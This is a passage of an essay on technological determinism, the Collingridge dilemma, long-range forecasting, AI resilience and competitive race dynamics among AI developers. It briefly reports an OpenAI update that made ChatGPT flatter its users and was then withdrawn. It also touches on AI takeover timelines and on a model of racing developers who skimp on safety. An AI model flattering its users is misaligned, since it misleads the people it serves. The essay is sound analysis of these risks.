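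The wheel therefore supports Barnett and colleagues' view of invention but counts against their view of use. Drago gives other cases that bear on timing. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own, because people there managed their common affairs in other ways.

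A determinist may answer that such societies weren't truly technological, so their detours don't count. Matthijs Maas, who writes about the history and governance of technology, examines this answer in *No True Scotland*. It is circular to define a real civilization by features such as stone monuments, roads and a standing army, and then observe that all civilizations have them. The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards is nearly circular too, because it uses much the same list. Cahokia, in North America, became a large, hierarchical society without a writing system.

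The surviving record also overrepresents durable materials. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers, perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall, in what is now Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down. Historians who judge past technology by its ruins will overestimate how much was built in stone, and probably how similar technology was across societies.

Maas takes most seriously the view that only the societies leading towards the industrial revolution matter. He objects that historians disagree about what caused that revolution. If cheap coal was decisive, most earlier technological choices hardly mattered, but if printing was, the choices that led to the press mattered a great deal. He concludes that historians should include unusual cases and judge each on its merits.

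This is sensible, but it establishes less than an opponent of determinism might want. Premodern cases show that the tree had more workable branches than people tend to assume, though not that a modern economy could stay on an unusual branch for long. The Maya, for example, had no foreign competitor selling carts. Maas himself quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change became easier to explain once capitalism put a steady economic force behind it.

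### The retreat to decisive advantages

Drago also notes that the essay's claim narrows as it goes on. At first, the claim is that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they become possible. By the discussion of nuclear power and cloning, it is only that people can't stop technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago calls this narrower claim unfalsifiable. If a society gives up a technology, the determinist can say that its advantage wasn't decisive, and if the society adopts it later, that its adoption was only delayed.

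The charge is fair for the historical examples, where Barnett and colleagues knew the outcome before they judged the advantage. It is less fair for the claim about AI, because they predict that full automation will prove decisive, though they don't say by when. Events could refute the claim if it specified a date, or a level of advantage beyond which no ban has ever lasted.

Past failures to control technology will also be a poor guide to the future if humanity gets better at acting together. The monarchs who tried to license printing and the officials who tried to restrict encryption had only the institutions of their day. AI itself might improve our ability to cooperate, as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest. This objection challenges the premise that people cannot choose among the branches of the tech tree, but not the idea of the tree itself. It is also speculative, and the talks between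 Washington and Beijing have not yet gone far enough to support it.

The essay's remaining historical claim is that someone will eventually develop every transformative technology. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a careful version of this claim, called the technological completion conjecture. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, states it as the claim that all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained, as long as scientific and technological effort does not cease.

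The conjecture is easy to misuse. It predicts that capabilities will be obtained, but not which devices will provide them, when or in what order they will arrive, or how they will be used. It would no longer apply if a war or a catastrophe ended research. It is also unproven, and observation could hardly refute it, since a capability that nobody has yet obtained may always turn up later. Someone can accept it entirely and still think it matters enormously whether a dangerous capability arrives in this decade or in three hundred years.

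### Competition as the mechanism

Barnett and colleagues describe a pattern and mention economic incentives, but they only briefly explain what forces societies onto one path. Dafoe gave a fuller explanation in his doctoral thesis and in a 2015 paper on who, if anyone, controls technological change.

He first had to make the subject respectable again, because scholars had come to use "technological determinism" mainly as an insult. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner had described technology almost as an agent with aims of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about and found people with interests and rival ideas, and many dead ends, but no such agent. Nothing in the early history of the bicycle, for example, guaranteed its present form.

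Dafoe replied that determinism covers several claims, some of them modest. In what he calls technological politics, people can build their politics into technology, as the planners of the Paris boulevards did when they made streets that cavalry could use against rioters. Technological momentum is the tendency of a system to become harder to change as people invest in it. For example, once Americans had spread their cities out for the car, dense centres for pedestrians were hard to bring back. Winner also stressed unintended consequences, which can take a society somewhere that no one would have predicted from its choices or from any inner logic of technology. Some very long trends, such as the growth in the energy that civilizations use, continue through many different local decisions.

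Scholars' views on this depend a good deal on the scale at which they work. Those who study single workshops or meetings tend to see choice, while those who study centuries tend to see necessity. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He imagines scientists who explain waves by the wind, or by stones falling into the water, and who laugh at a colleague who claims that the water rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague is right about the tides, despite not knowing how the Moon causes them. But a pattern is a weak basis for a theory without a mechanism to explain it, so Dafoe set out to supply a mechanism.

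Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. Any group may ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours must adopt it too or lose resources, territory and people to that group. After enough rounds, only the ways of life that compete well remain. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and usually without fighting, because leaders see the danger coming and adapt beforehand, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. A critic had argued that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

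Selection happens at several levels. Individual psychology and local culture determine what people try, economic and military rivalry determines much of what lasts, and the natural environment can eliminate even a society that beats all its rivals. Constructivist accounts fit this scheme as descriptions of the lower levels, where competition is weak and people have room to choose.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Samurai stayed at the top of a feudal order for more than 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

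Japan's case is unusually clear because the pressure came from outside and began on a known day. But it is only one case, and few countries could count on the sea to protect them as it protected Japan. Determinists can point out that the old order fell within fifteen years of that day. Their opponents can point out that it had already lasted two centuries, a delay long enough to satisfy almost anyone who wants to slow AI down.

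A more important limit is that Japan was responding to steamships that others had already built, so the case bears on whether societies adopt a technology, and much less on whether anyone invents it. Rivalry can encourage invention too, since governments pay for whatever they expect their enemies to have. But this pressure exists only while there are rivals, and it is weaker where competition is mild. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, though he notes that the fear of falling behind an adversary still motivates governments. Models of races address how such rivalry plays out among AI developers.

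### A fixed end with an open route

Even a convinced determinist can care about how a society reaches an outcome. The blog essay *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that the way people produce things largely shapes their society. It answers the image of the stream by pointing out that much of the world's water isn't in the ocean, and some has been frozen for over a million years. It then compares the countries that left the British Empire. It argues that they were all going to become independent because Britain was too small to hold them forever. Canada and Australia withdrew slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

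Even if full automation is coming regardless, a society that reaches it in five years has less time to prepare than one that reaches it in fifty, and the two may distribute the gains very differently. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible. Their claim that the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or leave it to others doesn't follow from what they say about the tech tree.

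The course of civilization sometimes depends on one person. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false and did not report an attack. He was right, and a different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war. Petrov's decision counts against the claim with which Barnett and colleagues begin, that the future course of civilization is already fixed to a first approximation. A nuclear war would have changed that course even if several inventors had been working on each new technology. The example does not count against the much smaller claim that someone was bound to invent nuclear weapons, which had already existed for decades.

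The future can also be open without anyone choosing it. Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny* observes that electric light let people paint their walls white, because kerosene lamps no longer stained them with soot. Electric motors freed factories from having to place their heaviest machines near a steam engine, which helped make the assembly line possible and changed what skills employers would pay for. Nobody decided on these results, and the essay argues that humanity has no "we" that could have. But it also argues that the absence of a destination is a reason for hope, since individuals can then still affect the direction. That is reasonable, but having an effect is easier than steering, and the people who wired the first houses changed the colour of walls without intending to.

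### How belief in inevitability feeds a race

A forecast about technology can help bring about what it predicts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, will transform society. It divides believers into a strong camp, who think the transformation is certain, and a weak camp, who think only that it is likely. Bostrom belongs to the weak camp because he says the outcome depends on whether progress continues and whether superintelligence is feasible.

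The strong camp must show that a machine can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past will hold and that progress will keep accelerating. Both sides of the debate have a poor record of forecasting with long-range curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth in coal output, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and critic of such predictions, fitted a curve that levels off to internet use in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

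The belief that AGI is inevitable affects how people act, whether or not it is true. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, argued in 1993 that being first to superhuman intelligence mattered so much that people would stop at nothing to get there. Fisher and Severini build on this to warn that companies and states have a strong reason to hurry if they think AGI is certain and that the first to build it will gain most. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

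Fisher and Severini argue for this effect but don't measure it. Their argument also depends on both beliefs, since a company that thought AGI was certain but saw no prize for coming first could wait. Anthropic used similar reasoning to justify dropping its promise to pause, assuming that less careful rivals would carry on. When one developer reasons this way, the others have more reason to do the same.

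An engineer who takes a job at Mechanize because they believe automation is coming anyway makes it come a little sooner. How much sooner depends on whether the company could have hired someone equally good. Drago thinks it often could not, because very few people can push the frontier of AI forward. He notes that Marx also thought the revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it.

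## Acting before the effects of a technology are known

Even people who are free to change a technology's course may not know which changes to make until change has become slow and costly. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

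The effects of a technology become known late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects only show once people have built it into products, sold it on a large scale and made it part of their economic and social lives. Nobody could have measured what cars do to cities by studying the few thousand on American roads in 1900.

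The technology then becomes hard to control because it is entrenched. Companies that have paid for factories and pipelines want to earn the money back. Engineers design other products around the technology, so nobody can remove it without changing those products too. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) observes that people quickly absorb new tools into daily life and then expect better ones soon. Anyone who makes a living from the technology also has a reason to defend it, often with money they earned from it.

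### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, and many cars would be unable to run on anything else, before the public and the government noticed.

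The manufacturer suspended sales that May while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee had about seven months. It examined drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further studies. Sales resumed in 1926, and ten years later about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

Strong evidence of harm to the general public took another generation to appear. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. The United States began cutting the lead content of petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after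 Henderson's warning.

By then every cause of entrenchment had taken effect. Refiners had invested in the lead additive, carmakers had designed high-compression engines that needed it, drivers liked the power, and the companies selling the additive had paid for most of the research into its safety. Carmakers' investment in catalytic converters then did much to end its use. American carmakers began fitting the converters in 1975 to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, and because lead ruins a converter, they now needed unleaded petrol themselves.

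The case fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Henderson foresaw both the harm and the entrenchment while the fuel was still new, but he lacked proof of harm, and officials would not act without it. How long ignorance lasts therefore depends partly on how much evidence people demand and who has to produce it. Genus and Stirling reread Collingridge's work with similar concerns in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, including who is accountable for an innovation and what role experts and the public should have.

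### Keeping mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge did not think control always had to come too late. If it did, the determinists would be right in practice. He recommended decisions that people can easily correct, and doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense.

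Uncertainty about a technology's effects favours short projects over long ones, many small units over a few huge ones, and keeping alternatives in use. A country that builds twenty small power stations one after another can change the design after the third, whereas a country that orders four giant reactors at once may discover a flaw after paying for all of them.

However, staying flexible costs money. A hospital that wants to be able to stop using AI to read scans must keep its radiologists in practice at reading them unaided. A rival that skips this will have lower costs as long as nothing goes wrong.

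*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether they still hold. The assumption about time, that a technology is changeable when young and fixed once mature, looks weakest for AI, which has become part of many people's lives while developers are still changing what it can do.

### AI's users and Europe's AI Act

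ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion users for September 2026, though this figure covers all its products.

OpenAI can correct a model much faster than a carmaker can correct an engine. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, days after releasing it. But users also form habits quickly. When OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o that August, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

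Dependence on a technology will probably be harder to undo than habitual use of it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

The European Union tried to act early. Its AI Act began as a proposal more than a year and a half before ChatGPT existed.

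| Date | The AI Act | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | ChatGPT does not exist |
| 2023 | Negotiators add duties for general-purpose models | 100 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules | More than 800 million |
| Summer 2026 | The delay becomes law | 1.2 billion by September, all OpenAI products |

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for, which did not work for chatbots with many uses. Parliament and the member states therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

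The strictest duties for permitted uses have yet to begin. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the Commission proposed in 2025 delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. The stated reason for the delay was that companies should first have the necessary technical standards and guidelines. Other parts of the law kept to the timetable. Full enforcement by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor of general-purpose models, was still set to start on 2 August 2026, according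 to ComplexDiscovery.

European lawmakers ran into both halves of Collingridge's dilemma with the AI Act. They drafted it too early to allow for ChatGPT, the most widely used AI product of the decade. By the time the Act's high-risk rules apply, employers and banks will have had five years since ChatGPT's release to build such tools into their routines. The official explanation for the delay is slow work on standards, not entrenchment, and it is believable. The Act has also proved fairly easy to amend, which Collingridge would have counted in its favour.

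### How well people foresee technology decades ahead

The dilemma would matter less if people could see a technology's effects decades in advance. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence that they can. He concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasts of ten years or more, mostly because forecasters didn't state them in a form that anyone could score.

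Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (the true figure was about 370). Others are harder to check because their terms are undefined, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so one who was right half the time might have been suitably unsure or severely overconfident. Few studies allow a comparison with a simple method such as extending the current trend. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of the best-known forecasting exercises ever checked how accurate the forecasts were.

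Karnofsky, whose ship analogy separated steering from rowing, later commissioned a simpler test from a group called Arb Research. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. Arb gathered 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of the total, extracted every prediction about technology it could find, and judged each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The figures below cover predictions at least 30 years ahead and leave out the ambiguous ones. The third column is the first minus the second.

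| Writer | All predictions correct | What technology could do | How it would interact with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Karnofsky considers this record fine overall, given how little effort the writers put into their predictions. In 1964, Asimov foresaw that people would study documents on their phone screens. But all three writers predicted the technology itself better than its role in economic and cultural life, and anyone who wants to steer a technology needs to know those effects. The difference may be partly luck, since some of the groups of predictions are small, but it is what Collingridge would have expected.

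Hit rates also depend heavily on who scores them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86 per cent. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of predictions that a supporter had cited in support of that figure and judged 7 per cent of them accurate. Luu scored two other futurists, Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. The better predictors in Luu's sample knew their subject deeply and learned from their errors, while the poor ones applied a favourite big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Luu picked the better predictors from memory, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

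The most careful evidence on long-range forecasting comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers once the 25 years were up. Each forecast's score is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

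Specialists had an average error score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters, so expertise helped. Specialists did no better than the others on borders (0.097 compared with 0.092), and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second, and the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being accurate.

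Some foresight over 25 years seems possible when a process moves slowly and experts understand it. A nuclear weapons programme, for example, takes years and needs special equipment. The growth of computing power for AI is perhaps comparable, but how billions of people will use AI probably isn't.

AI systems have recently become much better at forecasting events a few months ahead. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. That September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

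These results don't show whether the bots can forecast events decades ahead. Muehlhauser made the same point about an earlier tournament, in which most questions ran for one to six months. A forecaster can learn from the outcomes of hundreds of such questions in a year, but from only about two rounds of 25-year forecasts in a career. If a bot makes a 25-year forecast today, nobody can score it until 2051.

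### Releasing AI in steps

If nobody can foresee the effects of AI well, developers can try to discover them by seeing how people use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and larger ones over the following months. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Using a technology reveals problems that tests miss. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A gradual release would have exposed the failure while only a few wards were using the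 tool.

Gradual release works less well when harm is slow. In 1925, American authorities suspended sales of leaded petrol while a committee investigated, but seven months of examining adults could not reveal what the fuel would do to children over decades. A release can also reveal a problem too late for the developer to fix it. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made its model flatter users because the model ran on the company's own computers, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. Even when a developer can withdraw a model, doing so would not reverse the deaths if the model had already helped someone start a deadly pandemic.

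Even a small chance of such a disaster adds up over many releases. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula for cumulative risk, 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *f* is the chance in each period and *T* is the number of periods. Suppose, for illustration, that each release carried an independent 1 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe. The total risk would be about 18 per cent after 20 releases and about 40 per cent after 50. A record of nineteen harmless releases would be weak evidence that the twentieth was safe, especially if it were more capable than the rest.

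### Looking hard and steering slightly

The economist Hanson thinks people greatly overestimate how much they can steer the future. In *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, he compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast, murky river at night who hears rough water ahead. Wishing for another river is useless, and so is swimming for the best-looking spot, because it is probably out of reach. The swimmer should look closely at the few places within reach, work out where the rocks are, and move a little to one side.

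Hanson's reason is that people coordinate poorly. There is no world government, organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead, and coordination gets harder over larger distances and longer times. He therefore wants people to start by working out what will happen if they do nothing. He thinks the world today is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it, though that claim seems hard to test.

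Hanson's advice is modest and probably right about where to begin, but it relies on foresight, which he says is the hard part. The evidence on forecasting suggests that people often can't foresee a technology's dangers, particularly the social ones. He warns against waiting too long to start a plan, but doesn't say how to tell when that point has come. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts asked him about efforts to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and he answered that "probably now isn't the right time". ChatGPT appeared three years later. Hanson could fairly reply that work done in 2019 might have been wasted on the wrong kind of system, but laws and treaties take longer than three years to build.

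Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told Rob Wiblin in an interview (2026) that he thinks AI powerful enough to take over the world is as likely to arrive after 2038 as before it, but that he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. He concludes that governments should hedge against an early arrival while also starting on institutions and agreements that may need many years. This is better than preparing for a single date because, although it takes more resources, a wrong guess does less damage.

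### Preparing for harms nobody foresaw

Society can also prepare to withstand harms without knowing exactly what they will be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe such resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the effects will be slowed by how fast people and organisations can change. They therefore want to reform institutions as well as protect them. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to make drug trials faster and more efficient, since AI that discovers drugs quickly is of little use if each trial still takes years.

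Resilience is the response closest to Collingridge's own, because it aims to make mistakes survivable without having to predict them. Much of it would be useful whatever happened. A hospital that can operate without its computers is better prepared for a cyberattack, a power cut or a faulty AI update. Preparation can also start before anyone knows how likely a disaster is. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

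Resilience may not stay neglected for long. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion towards making society more resilient to AI. The foundation is tied to OpenAI, whose products help create the need for resilience, so others will have to judge whether the money funds the right work.

The position depends heavily on AI spreading slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay gives good evidence that it did so in the past. In the high-stakes fields the essay examines, organisations adopted AI techniques decades after they were invented, and mostly relied on simple statistical models. Pendleton and colleagues' warning about infrastructure suggests that this lag is now shrinking, and the growth in ChatGPT's users shows how fast AI can spread when nobody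 has to approve it first.

Critics also doubt that AI resembles the technologies the argument relies on. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If so, past recoveries are a weak guide. Relying on resilience also requires enough people and working institutions to remain to repair the damage. We can reasonably assume this after a banking failure or a wave of fraud, but not after a catastrophe that kills most people or under a regime that has used AI to make itself impossible to remove.

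Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes making AI systems safe in the first place as well as building resilience. But they criticise people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. The two sides disagree largely about how likely an irreversible harm is and whether it could arrive before institutions adapt. Society would have to act before such a harm occurred, and every developer able to cause it would have to hold back.

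## How competition produces futures nobody chose

AI developers might race even if every one of them would prefer that they all hold back. Many people find this hard to believe. In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson describes giving dozens of talks on his book *The Age of Em*, which forecasts an economy run by computer copies of human minds. Listeners kept objecting that such a future couldn't happen because most people wouldn't want it. Hanson thinks they assume social outcomes are a weighted average of what individuals want. When he asked what would prevent an unpopular outcome, the most common answer was a revolution, though revolutions are rare and often fail.

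A small example shows why the average is the wrong model. Suppose each of ten companies can skip a safety test. Skipping it earns the company 3 units, but the resulting loss of public trust takes 1 unit from each of the ten, including the company that skipped. Whatever the others do, a company is 2 units better off if it skips. But if all ten skip, each gains 3 units and loses 10, which leaves them all 7 units worse off than if nobody had skipped, an outcome all ten would vote against.

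Hanson notes that people accept that today's world has many features majorities dislike, but hold the future to a different standard. He suggests that they know so few details about the distant future that they judge it by basic values and forget practical obstacles.

### Farming and the evolutionary future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi compares the outcome with what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand if they could have set the world's course. A compromise that leaves everyone half satisfied still counts as chosen, and so does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. The definition doesn't require the result to be bad.

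Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than the foragers they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity, and foragers scattered over several continents had no way to choose together.

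Assadi presents this competitive account as a plausible reading of the evidence, including genetic signs that farmers themselves spread across Europe. The account establishes that competition can transform human life without anyone's consent, but not how often that happens.

Competition could also change what decision-makers want. Suppose AI workers come to make most decisions, and their owners copy the most productive ones and modify them to work harder. Over many rounds, interests that don't help with the job might disappear, much as whales lost their feet. If these workers later became free to choose the future, they would choose what competition had made them want.

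One objection is that modern countries do many uncompetitive things and survive. Assadi's example is nuclear energy, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. Assadi answers that the present may be unusual. People are far richer than survival requires, so they can afford inefficient choices, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out institutions poorly suited to it. If growth and invention eventually stop, both protections could disappear. That is possible but very distant, and AI developers are competing now.

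### Three ways to escape competition

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes people don't want. One reason to think such a government might arise, Assadi points out, is that human societies have grown from bands to cities to empires and superpowers. New ideologies can also unite people unexpectedly. In AD 600, someone wondering who might rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have studied the Persians and the Byzantines, and missed the rise of Islam. A world government could also arise through conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent might let it overpower everyone else.

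However, no state has ever ruled the world. International bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help from a country that defies them but can't use force. A leap in growth might reach several countries at once, and nuclear weapons protect even poor states. A world government would also have to last, and it would bring its own dangers.

Strong agreements between rivals could also restrain competition without a common ruler, as the agreement to protect the ozone layer did for one problem. But even sensible parties can fail to agree if they have different information about each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the land 60 to 40 and avoid the deaths a war would cause. But the division would make the stronger country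 even stronger, and nothing would stop it from then demanding the rest.

Assadi thinks technology might help with this. Countries could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they broke a treaty, and AI systems might share their code to prove that they would keep a promise. But technology also helps people deceive each other. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that would secretly let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon. Assadi also raises the possibility that people's aims will converge as they grow richer or settle factual disputes, which would leave less to bargain over.

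The last escape from the military-economic competition that Dafoe describes is a strong advantage for defence, because competition can force a society to adapt only if its rivals can reach it. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't cross the sea to take their land. Space might one day offer similar protection, since distances are enormous and the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from each other. But nobody knows whether advanced weapons will favour attack or defence. A group that hoped to live as it liked once it was safe would also first have to compete successfully without losing its original values.

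### What the lower bound assumes

Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability. Let *G* stand for world government, *C* for strong coordination and *D* for strong defensive advantage. Then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no *G*) × P(no *C*, given no *G*) × P(no *D*, given no *G* and no *C*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the chance of no world government at 0.7, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 0.6, and the chance of no defensive advantage given both at 0.7. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.29. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. A 10 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong would lower the result to about 0.26.

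An optimist doesn't need to be sure of any single escape. If each of the three has about a 63 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all three fail is about 5 per cent. Those odds would be easier to defend if the failures were independent, but they probably aren't. The mistrust that prevents a world government would also get in the way of treaties, so the estimated chance that treaties fail should be higher than it would be if they were judged alone.

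The formula also leaves out a fourth factor, the probability that competition without any of the three conditions leads somewhere almost no one would choose. The product is a lower bound only if that probability is 1. Assadi finds it difficult to see how such competition could lead anywhere else, but that isn't a proof. If the probability were one half, including it would reduce the product in the example from 0.29 to about 0.15.

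There are good reasons to put that chance below one. Shops compete by selling things people want, and governments that needed healthy soldiers and skilled workers had a reason to pay for clinics and schools. Assadi accepts that evolutionary processes largely produced today's world and that it contains many good things. Most people now are richer and live longer than nearly all their ancestors, including the foragers who lost their land. Unplanned competition might happen to produce a future that people would have chosen.

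The total could also be higher than the product, because the three conditions make a deliberate choice possible without guaranteeing one. A world government that couldn't foresee the effects of a technology might ban the wrong things. I would use the formula mainly to identify the beliefs someone's confidence depends on, and much less to calculate a number.

### Racing to build AI first

Whether competition ends badly depends on what it rewards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which it rewards taking risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability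 *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

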